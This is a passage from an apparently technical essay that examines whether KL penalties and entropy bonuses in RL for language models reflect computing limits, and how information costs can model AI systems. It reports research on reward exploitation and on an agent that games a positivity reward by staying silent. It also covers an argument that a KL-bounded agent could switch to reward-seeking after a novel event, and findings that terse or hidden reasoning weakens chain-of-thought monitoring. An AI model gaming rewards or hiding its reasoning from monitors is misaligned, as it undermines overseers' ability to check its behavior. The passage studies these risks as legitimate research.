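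RL changes the base model in a similar way. It raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the divergence between the two models was largest at the first two tokens and small afterward. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, later tokens matter more. A program generated responses with a base model but substituted the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of RL's accuracy gain on AIME problems. The average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504. The program had to run both models at every step, which a single network trained to produce the same policy wouldn't need to do.

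How far training moves a model from its reference depends on the training method. This weakens one possible defense of the computing-limit reading, that the penalty stands for the work of training because longer runs often move a model further. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. At the same accuracy on a new task, supervised fine-tuning moved the model further from its starting point, even though the model doesn't have to generate any responses during that training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, forcing the opening gave Olmo-3-7B the accuracy that ordinary RL reached after about 100 training steps.

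### A coefficient that engineers choose

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different KL penalties, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The coefficient β wouldn't depend on the subject of the questions if it were the unit cost of computation on a given chip. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.04 in one set of experiments and 0.001 in another.

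Researchers have proposed several other reasons for including KL penalties and entropy bonuses. Most of these reasons lead to the same formula, so one can't tell from the optimal policy which is right. But they have different implications for when an engineer should weaken the penalty or bonus.

| Reading | When to weaken the term |
|---|---|
| Limit on computation | Computation becomes cheaper |
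| Bayesian inference | The reward becomes stronger evidence of what is good |
| Protection against an adversary | The reward becomes less likely to be wrong or to change |
| Exploration | The program has already found good actions |
| Limiting reward exploitation | The reward becomes harder to exploit |
| Limiting forgetting | The model's other skills matter less |

### Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior belief about which responses are good, and the reward as evidence. In the four-action problem, the reward is nine-to-one evidence for the good action over each alternative, so Bayes' rule raises that action's probability from 0.25 to 0.75. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on the same equivalence between KL-penalized training and Bayesian inference for agents that act over many steps.

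Under this reading, an engineer with unlimited computation and a perfect reward would still keep the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so a model that should write varied text may produce the same few sentences. If the penalty stood for a computing limit, it should disappear as computation became unlimited.

The Bayesian reading also separates the target distribution from the method of reaching it, whether training or sampling. But Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't yet explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in some experiments.

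### Protection against an adversary

According to a theorem in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, an agent that maximizes free energy acts as if it were playing against an imaginary opponent. The opponent can lower the rewards of the agent's favorite actions but pays an exponentially growing penalty for doing so. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a guarantee from this idea. Their opponent may lower each action's reward by an amount Δ(x), or raise it if Δ(x) is negative, as long as

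Σ Q(x) exp(αΔ(x)) ≤ 1

After any such change, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as its free energy was before.

In the four-action problem, the opponent does the most harm to the agent that is right 75 percent of the time by lowering the good action's reward by 0.5 and raising each bad action's reward by 0.5. Every action is then worth 0.5, which equals the agent's free energy. If an agent always takes the good action, the opponent can lower that action's reward by 0.63, leaving the agent with 0.37.

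This reading predicts that a more random policy will perform better when conditions change after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the one trained without the bonus almost always hit it. Interpreting the bonus as a limit on computation does not predict this difference.

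The entropy bonus has to be fairly large to provide this protection. Oddly, Eysenbach and Levine's analysis also suggested that the policy isn't protected under the reward it trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues analyzed divergence from a prior instead of entropy and found that it is.

### Exploration

Engineers often justify the entropy bonus by saying that a random policy keeps trying new actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that many papers train a policy with the bonus and then test it with the randomness removed. Picking the most likely action takes no more arithmetic than drawing one at random, whereas removing the randomness should take extra work if it came from a limit on computation.

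They also describe tasks in which lasting randomness helps. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, the left one with probability 0.8, and the agent follows the same policy on every attempt. If it always looks left, it will never find a cookie that is in the right jar. The best policy makes the chance of opening each jar proportional to the square root of the probability that the jar holds the cookie. The agent then looks left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that remembered its failures would try the left jar and then the right, and would need 1.2 on average. Here randomness makes up for a real limit, the lack of memory between attempts, but the policy's entropy doesn't measure that limit.

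### Reward exploitation and forgetting

For language models, a common reason for the KL penalty is that the reward is imperfect. Training, like best-of-n sampling, can favor responses that the scoring model overrates, and keeping the policy near the reference model limits this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared RL with best-of-n sampling and found that RL used far more KL divergence to achieve similar gains. It concluded that KL divergence is an inadequate measure of how much a method has optimized. KL divergence is also a poor measure of the computation needed to answer a question. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses for each answer, while the RL-trained model generates only one, despite being further from the reference model.

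The penalty may serve another purpose, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets its other skills. They trained a small network to sort images of digits into odd and even, and a curve based on divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it explained 71 percent. When they trained the small network on labels chosen to minimize divergence, it forgot even less than it did under RL.

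*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger divergence didn't lead to more forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the 96 percent figure without noting that it comes from the small network.

These studies measured D(Q‖P), the reverse of the divergence in the free-energy formula, and the two can differ greatly. In the four-action problem, for example, an agent that always takes the good action has a D(P‖Q) of 1.386 nats but an infinite D(Q‖P). Also, forgetting results from changing a network's weights, which does not change the amount of arithmetic needed to run the network.

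### Training without the KL term

*DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL term on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point. DAPO also rewards a model for correct final answers instead of using a learned model of preferences, which makes the reward harder to exploit. Dropping the penalty therefore fits the exploitation reading well. If the penalty stood for a computing limit, we would expect DAPO to keep it, because long reasoning uses a great deal of computation.

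DAPO penalizes length directly. The penalty is zero for responses of up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5 after the penalty. Adding this penalty raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 38 to 41 percent. The complete system reached 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for ordinary GRPO, but the published breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL term.

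The system still limits how much each update changes the policy. Once an update has multiplied a token's probability by 1.28, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. The usual limit is 1.2. The higher limit lets rare tokens become common sooner, and it kept the model's responses from becoming nearly identical early in training, without an entropy bonus.

Dropping the KL term can be harmful. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a KL penalty made more errors as training went on when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty measured divergence from the recent policy that had generated the training data, not from a separate reference model. It kept the updated policy close enough to that earlier one that the same data could be used for several updates.

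*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) trains a model with RL on hard questions and reduces its KL divergence from a teacher model on easy ones. Reducing the divergence saves tokens here only if the teacher's responses are shorter than the model's.

### Simple behavior at a low price

A KL penalty may fail to restrain an agent's behavior even when the reference model imitates trustworthy people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider an ideal imitator that predicts people's actions by Bayes' rule. Its prior covers every possible program for making such predictions, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. Engineers then train an agent to earn reward while keeping its divergence from the imitator low.

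One program predicts that people will go on behaving as usual. Another makes the same predictions until a simple event occurs that has never happened before, and after that predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. The two programs' predictions match for everything so far, so no amount of past data can be evidence for one over the other.

The second program is longer by L bits, which describe the event and the reward and include the code for a search over policies. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behavior a weight of at least 2^−L. If the agent waits for the event and then seeks reward, its total divergence from the imitator is at most L bits. If L is 100, this bound is 69 nats, whether the agent acts for a day or a century. The search could take any amount of computation, because L measures the length of the code, not its running time.

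More data about people would help very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex extremely slowly as data accumulate.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, as the reference. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats in total. It used much of this limit early on to establish a pattern of silence on both sides, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral's better 89 percent of the time.

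When the conversation was longer but the allowance stayed the same, the share of empty replies rose, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence instead of the average.

The experiment supports the claim that simple behavior needs little divergence, but not the claim that the best way to earn reward is simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

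### Where a penalty could match a real limit

KL divergence measures a real communication load when one machine has to send another instructions for departing from the reference model. Suppose a small device runs Olmo-3-7B, and a server signals when it should open with "Okay". The device would produce that opening 14 percent of the time by itself, so an efficient code needs about 2.8 bits to specify it, which is the 1.97 nats calculated earlier. More generally, if both machines share a source of random numbers, the server can convey an action drawn from P in about D(P‖Q) bits, plus an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the divergence. β would then be the penalty per nat sent over the link, but it would not cover the computation the device still has to do for all 6,700 tokens.

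An engineer can compress a trained model by storing only its changes to the reference model's weights. With suitable coding, the size of those changes can come close to a KL divergence between two distributions over weights. The divergence between the models' outputs is a different quantity and doesn't determine this size. For example, an instruction to begin every response with "chicken" takes up a few bytes, but following it creates a large divergence from a reference model that almost never begins that way.

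Divergence can also affect running time when a small model does some of a large model's work. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. The checking rule preserves the large model's policy P and accepts each proposal from the draft model Q with probability Σ min(P(x), Q(x)). In the four-action problem, that probability is 0.5. A low divergence guarantees few rejections, and a divergence of 0.549 nats limits them to at most 52 percent of proposals. An engineer could therefore save time by penalizing divergence from the draft model. Ordinary training penalizes divergence from a reference model as large as the trained one, and a model that size would be useless as a draft.

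An engineer could also choose β to suit a computing budget, because rejection sampling needs fewer draws to reach the optimal policy when β is larger. With rewards between 0 and 1, setting β to 0.2 keeps the average number of draws below about 150. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes a related effect in a theoretical model of training, where β helps make learning tractable in much the same way as a clear gap between the best action and the rest. In both cases, the right β depends on the method. An engineer who switched from rejection sampling to a trained network could lower β without adding arithmetic per token.

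## Using information costs to model AI systems

An analyst can also use the free-energy formula to describe a finished AI system, regardless of how it was trained. The analyst treats the system as an information-bounded agent and fits a prior, utilities and an inverse temperature α to its choices. The fitted model might help the analyst predict what the system will do with more computing power, infer its goals, or compare it with other systems. The analyst can often set the system's computing budget directly and see what changes, which psychologists can't do with people.

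### What a larger budget does to α

The formula does not specify how α changes with computing power, so an analyst who wants to forecast the effect of a larger budget has to add a rule for this. Suppose a system draws several answers from a language model, and a checking program picks out a right answer if there is one. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The prior is the model's success rate on a single draw, 20 percent for easy questions and 2 percent for hard ones.

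| Answers drawn | Success on easy questions | Fitted α | Success on hard questions | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.75 | 8% | 1.42 |
| 16 | 97% | 4.93 | 28% | 2.93 |

If an analyst fits α to the hard questions at four draws and assumes that α grows in proportion to the number of draws, they will predict 86 percent success on the hard questions at 16 draws. If they instead use the α fitted to the easy questions at 16 draws, they will predict 74 percent. The true figure is 28 percent, even though the machine is the same throughout. An analyst who counts draws can calculate this figure from the success rate of a single draw.

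In the formula, raising α can never lower expected utility, but real systems sometimes do worse when they compute for longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reports that extended reasoning can reduce language models' accuracy on tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as the order of a list after many swaps. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50 percent at a depth of 19 to 31 steps. On one test of this kind, models that could call tools were right 76 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 42 percent for those that only reasoned in writing. Yiu's analysis also suggests that the models were not limited by their total capacity in bits.

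Counting a resource doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, lists three quantities that engineers can vary when a model runs: the length of its written reasoning, the number of times it loops through the same layers, and the number of copies working together. Some models stop improving once they use more computation on a task than they used in training, while others keep improving. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving at that point, and that developers have begun to get past this limit only within the last year.

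To measure this, Tillman finds the amount of computation per task, N, that covers 99 percent of the computing used in training. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The "slope" is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the earlier trend. For example, if a model scores 60 percent at N, and at ten times N it scores 70 percent instead of the predicted 80, the slope is 0.5. People outside the company that trained the model usually don't know N, so they can't tell whether a forecast goes beyond the model's training range. One also can't infer the ceiling or the slope from a value of α fitted at ordinary budgets.

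### Charging an agent for each decision

Engineers can also build an agent that takes account of its own computation. DQN, a standard program for learning Atari video games, normally makes 12 decisions per second. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let it choose how long to hold each action, so it could make between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second. They subtracted a fixed penalty from its reward for each decision. For each game, the penalty equaled the average reward per decision that ordinary DQN earned after training.

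Across 46 games, the modified program averaged 3.6 decisions per second, and it scored higher than ordinary DQN in 75 percent of them. The saving is easier to interpret than the higher scores, because holding an action may help a program learn for other reasons, such as better exploration. Both programs also trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game. In Pong, the modified program tended to decide more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often while the ball was moving away.

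Orenstein and colleagues then varied the penalty for each decision from a tenth of its usual value to ten times that value in three games. The agents made more decisions as the penalty fell. Their scores hardly changed in Pong, but in Breakout and Asterix they gave up points to save computation when the penalty was high. An analyst could use these results to predict how the agents would respond to cheaper computing, at least within the range tested.

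The number of decisions is a good measure of computation here because each decision runs the same network and the same learning process. An information cost would not reflect the computation saved by making fewer decisions. Suppose the agent needs to hold the joystick up for eight of DQN's usual decision periods. It can decide once and hold the joystick, or run its network eight times and choose "up" each time. The joystick moves the same way in both cases, so the KL divergence of its movements from any prior is the same, but the second method takes eight times as much computation.

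The number of decisions would be a poor measure of computation for a language model, which might write ten tokens before one decision and 10,000 before the next. The price per decision also needs a justification. Orenstein and colleagues describe a case where the price has a natural justification. A program that points a solar panel at the sun uses some of the electricity the panel produces, so its reward can be the electricity left over.

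### Pricing the surprise of reasoning tokens

For language models, the obvious price is a fixed amount per token. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, argue that this treats an essential step and a piece of filler alike. They instead price each token by its surprisal under a separate language model Q, which doesn't see the question:

C(z) = −Σ log Q(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

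Here z is the written reasoning and zₜ is its token number t. Training gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracts β times C(z). If Q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, each token adds the same amount to C(z), so the penalty is proportional to the length of the reasoning. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token adds 11.9 nats.

Massoli and colleagues derive this penalty from the conditional information bottleneck, which favors reasoning that adds information about the answer beyond what the question provides, and as little other information as possible. It differs from the KL penalties of ordinary training. KL divergence equals the average surprisal minus the entropy of the model's own reasoning. A model that writes exactly as Q would has zero KL divergence at any length, while its total surprisal keeps growing as it writes. Surprisal therefore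 tracks length more closely, though it still doesn't measure arithmetic. At one of their settings, with β at 0.00005, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for a response of 2,000 tokens that average 1 nat each. It subtracts the same amount for a response of 4,000 tokens that average 0.5 nats each, which takes at least twice as much arithmetic to write.

In tests on small reasoning models, the milder of two penalties raised DeepScaleR-1.5B's average accuracy on five sets of math problems by 1.5 percentage points and shortened its reasoning by about 24 percent. A rival method that penalizes departures from a target length shortened the reasoning a lot but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 13.8 points. Reasoning became shorter when the prior, Q, was a 7-billion-parameter model than when it was a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

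This is good evidence that surprisal can be a useful training incentive, but not that it measures computation, because changing Q changes a response's surprisal without changing the computation needed to write it. Massoli and colleagues themselves report the savings in tokens. Shorter reasoning can also have a disadvantage that neither surprisal nor token count measures. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that training a model to write only what the task needs can remove information that people or programs use to check its behavior.

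### Goals inferred from a limited search

Forecasts also depend on what the system is trying to do. To infer an agent's goals from its choices, analysts often assume the exponential rule with a uniform prior. Under this assumption, an agent that usually takes an option appears to value it, and one that takes two options equally often appears to be indifferent between them. The inference fails when the agent can't work out which option is better.

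Suppose an agent in a maze chooses between two corridors. It searches eight steps ahead and nearly always heads for the best thing it finds. On some trials, a coin worth 1 is three steps down one corridor and the other is empty. The agent takes the coin 95 percent of the time. On other trials, a gem worth 10 is twelve steps down one corridor. The agent can't search that far, so it chooses at random and gets the gem half the time.

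An analyst who assumes the exponential rule and a uniform prior concludes that the agent likes coins and is indifferent to gems. The analyst then uses the fitted α to forecast the agent's choice between a coin three steps away in one corridor and a gem twelve steps away in the other. The forecast is that the agent will choose the coin 95 percent of the time, which is correct as long as the agent searches eight steps ahead. If more computing power doubles α, the forecast rises to 99.7 percent. But if the extra power lets the agent search 16 steps ahead, it will find the gem and nearly always choose it, so the forecast will be wrong.

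The temperature model would fail even if the analyst knew the agent's utilities. Explaining the agent's random choices when the gem is far away would require an α of zero, but that also predicts random choices when the coin is nearby. Any search depth from 3 to 11 steps explains the agent's choices in both cases. Under this explanation, the trials with a distant gem provide no evidence about whether the agent wants gems. To find out, the analyst has to move the gem closer or give the agent more time.

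Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turn this idea into a statistical method. They assume that the agent runs a particular algorithm and that its budget b, the length of time the algorithm runs, varies from one decision to the next. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a|s) = Σ p(b) P_b(a|s), over all budgets b

where P_b(a|s) is the probability of the action if the algorithm stops after b steps, and p(b) is the probability of that budget. The analyst fits p(b), and can fit the agent's rewards at the same time. This would be slow if the analyst had to run the algorithm afresh for every budget. Jacob and colleagues therefore use algorithms that can stop at any step and still give an answer, so that one long run also provides the answers for all shorter budgets.

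They compared the method with models that fit a different parameter.

| Task | Accuracy with a fitted budget | Accuracy with the rival parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next move of simulated agents in a maze | 44% | 20% |
| Work out which color a person is describing, with players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| The same task, with rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Predict people's chess moves, with players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |

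The rival parameter was a temperature in the first three rows. In chess, it was the weight a search program gives to an initial guess about which moves people play. That weight is closer to a penalty for departing from a prior.

The maze result is by far the largest, but the test favored the budget model because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' moves with the same kind of search the model assumes. The method almost perfectly recovered the search depths of the five agents, which ranged from 1 to 20 steps, while the fitted temperatures did not differ significantly between agents. The two approaches predicted data from people about equally well.

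The fitted budgets were more informative than these accuracy figures suggest. In the color game, a player's budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. Jacob and colleagues inferred that the weakest players described colors literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's reasoning into account. In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. The link with allowed time is a useful check because the game's rules set the time limit independently of the moves being modeled.

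Information costs can also be used for this kind of inference. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe a decision-maker with three KL-style costs, including one for departing from a default policy and one for how the decision-maker turns observations into beliefs. They want to learn, for example, how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs are. An information cost is reasonable for these questions because the answers describe patterns in behavior and don't depend on how long the doctor spent thinking.

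Jarrett and colleagues stress that an analyst can't learn anything useful about an agent's goals from its behavior without assuming something about how it plans, which is in line with Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier proof. They therefore have the analyst fix some parts of the model and infer the rest from data. Inferring a latent budget also requires such assumptions, because an analyst who assumes the wrong search algorithm could infer the wrong budget and the wrong goal. With an AI system, the analyst can test the assumption by running the same system at several known budgets. If its choices change as the budget grows, the earlier choices may have reflected a computing limit instead of a preference.

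### How many bits does a system need?

Some researchers compare AI systems by measuring how much information each one needs to reproduce a target. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, count the bits in the shortest message they can find that lets a system reconstruct a text, a chess move or a protein sequence. A system with better knowledge or tools needs a shorter message. Like the budgeted measures of information discussed earlier, the message's length depends on what the system receiving it can compute.

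In one experiment, the system had to retell a short story from a summary, and another language model judged whether the retelling was close enough. Qin and Zhang varied how many candidate summaries the system could try before choosing the one with the shortest code.

| Summaries tried | Bits per story |
|---|---|
| 1 | 292.1 |
| 2 | 238.9 |
| 8 | 175.3 |
| 32 | 137.8 |
| 64 | 127.5 |

The second summary saved 53 bits, while the last 32 saved about a third of a bit each. Bits therefore do not convert to computation at a fixed rate, even within one system doing one task. A curve like this is still more useful than a single score, because it shows what each increase in budget achieves, and because one system may need fewer bits than another at a small budget but more at a large one. The experiments were small, and this one relied on the language model's judgment of the stories.

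A tool that needs little computation can reduce codelength more than a long search does. On text with every line reversed, giving the system a program that reverses lines cut the codelength from 2.877 to 0.742 bits per byte, a 74 percent reduction. Reversing a line takes almost no computation. Trying 64 summaries instead of one reduced codelength by 56 percent. Qin and Zhang conclude that a codelength has meaning only alongside the tasks, the standard for accepting a reconstruction, the model, its tools and its computing budget.

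*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares information with computation in systems where a small model summarizes documents for a larger one. It estimates the mutual information between each document and its summary. On a set of medical records, a summarizer with 7 billion weights wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter than one with 1.5 billion, and each token carried 5.5 times as much information. The 7-billion-weight model does about 4.7 times as much arithmetic per token but writes far fewer tokens, so it used only 1.3 percent more arithmetic per summary.

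The larger model uses 78 percent fewer tokens than the smaller one and conveys about 20 percent more information per summary, but it does almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic, so a comparison of the two depends heavily on the unit. Information per token was still a good guide to quality. Its correlation with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was −0.84. He and colleagues propose mutual information as a proxy for the quality of a summary and calculate the amount of computation separately.

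### Computation that leaves no visible tokens

The tokens a model writes are easy to count, but their number is an imperfect measure of the model's computation, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as perplexity falls during the initial training on text, and that some changes to a network's design also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity.

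If better training lowers a model's perplexity without changing its size or design, the model does the same arithmetic per token but achieves more with it. The token count still tracks arithmetic but understates how much reasoning the model has done. A looped network runs the text through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so its token count understates the arithmetic too. A 7-billion-weight model performs about 14 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens if it goes through its layers once per token, and about 56 trillion if it goes through them four times.

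An analyst who compares systems by their computation needs to count operations, including those of every copy and tool that contributed to the answer. Developers often don't publish enough about a model's design for outsiders to do this. An information cost can't replace this count, because it is the same for a looped network and an ordinary one with the same policy.

### When to use an information cost, and what to report

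An information cost is reasonable for summarizing how a system's choices depart from a known default, such as a published reference model, when the analyst doesn't need to know how long the system took to make them. It also suits cases where the scarce resource is communication, as when one model sends instructions to another over a slow link. For a forecast, the system should keep the same design and face the same kinds of tasks, and the analyst should have evidence of how α changes with the budget over the relevant range. If the system searches by drawing from the prior, the analyst can calculate its success rate from the number of draws, without α.

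Any report of such a model should state the prior, why the analyst chose it, and how the analyst listed the options. If the prior is a language model, the report should give the exact version, since Massoli and colleagues got different results from two priors of different sizes. It should also describe the distribution of tasks because, as the example of easy and hard questions showed, a value of α fitted to one set of tasks can fail badly on another. Finally, it should state the scale of the utilities and whether the analyst fitted α once or separately for each budget.

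Finally, the analyst should report how the model compares with measured computation. The analyst can run the system at several budgets, recording tokens, samples, loops and arithmetic operations, and fit the model without the results from the largest budget. The rule linking α to computation then has to predict those results. It should also predict the results on a second set of tasks with different chances of success. A rule fitted to the easy questions in the first example would match their success rates at every budget but overestimate success on the hard ones.
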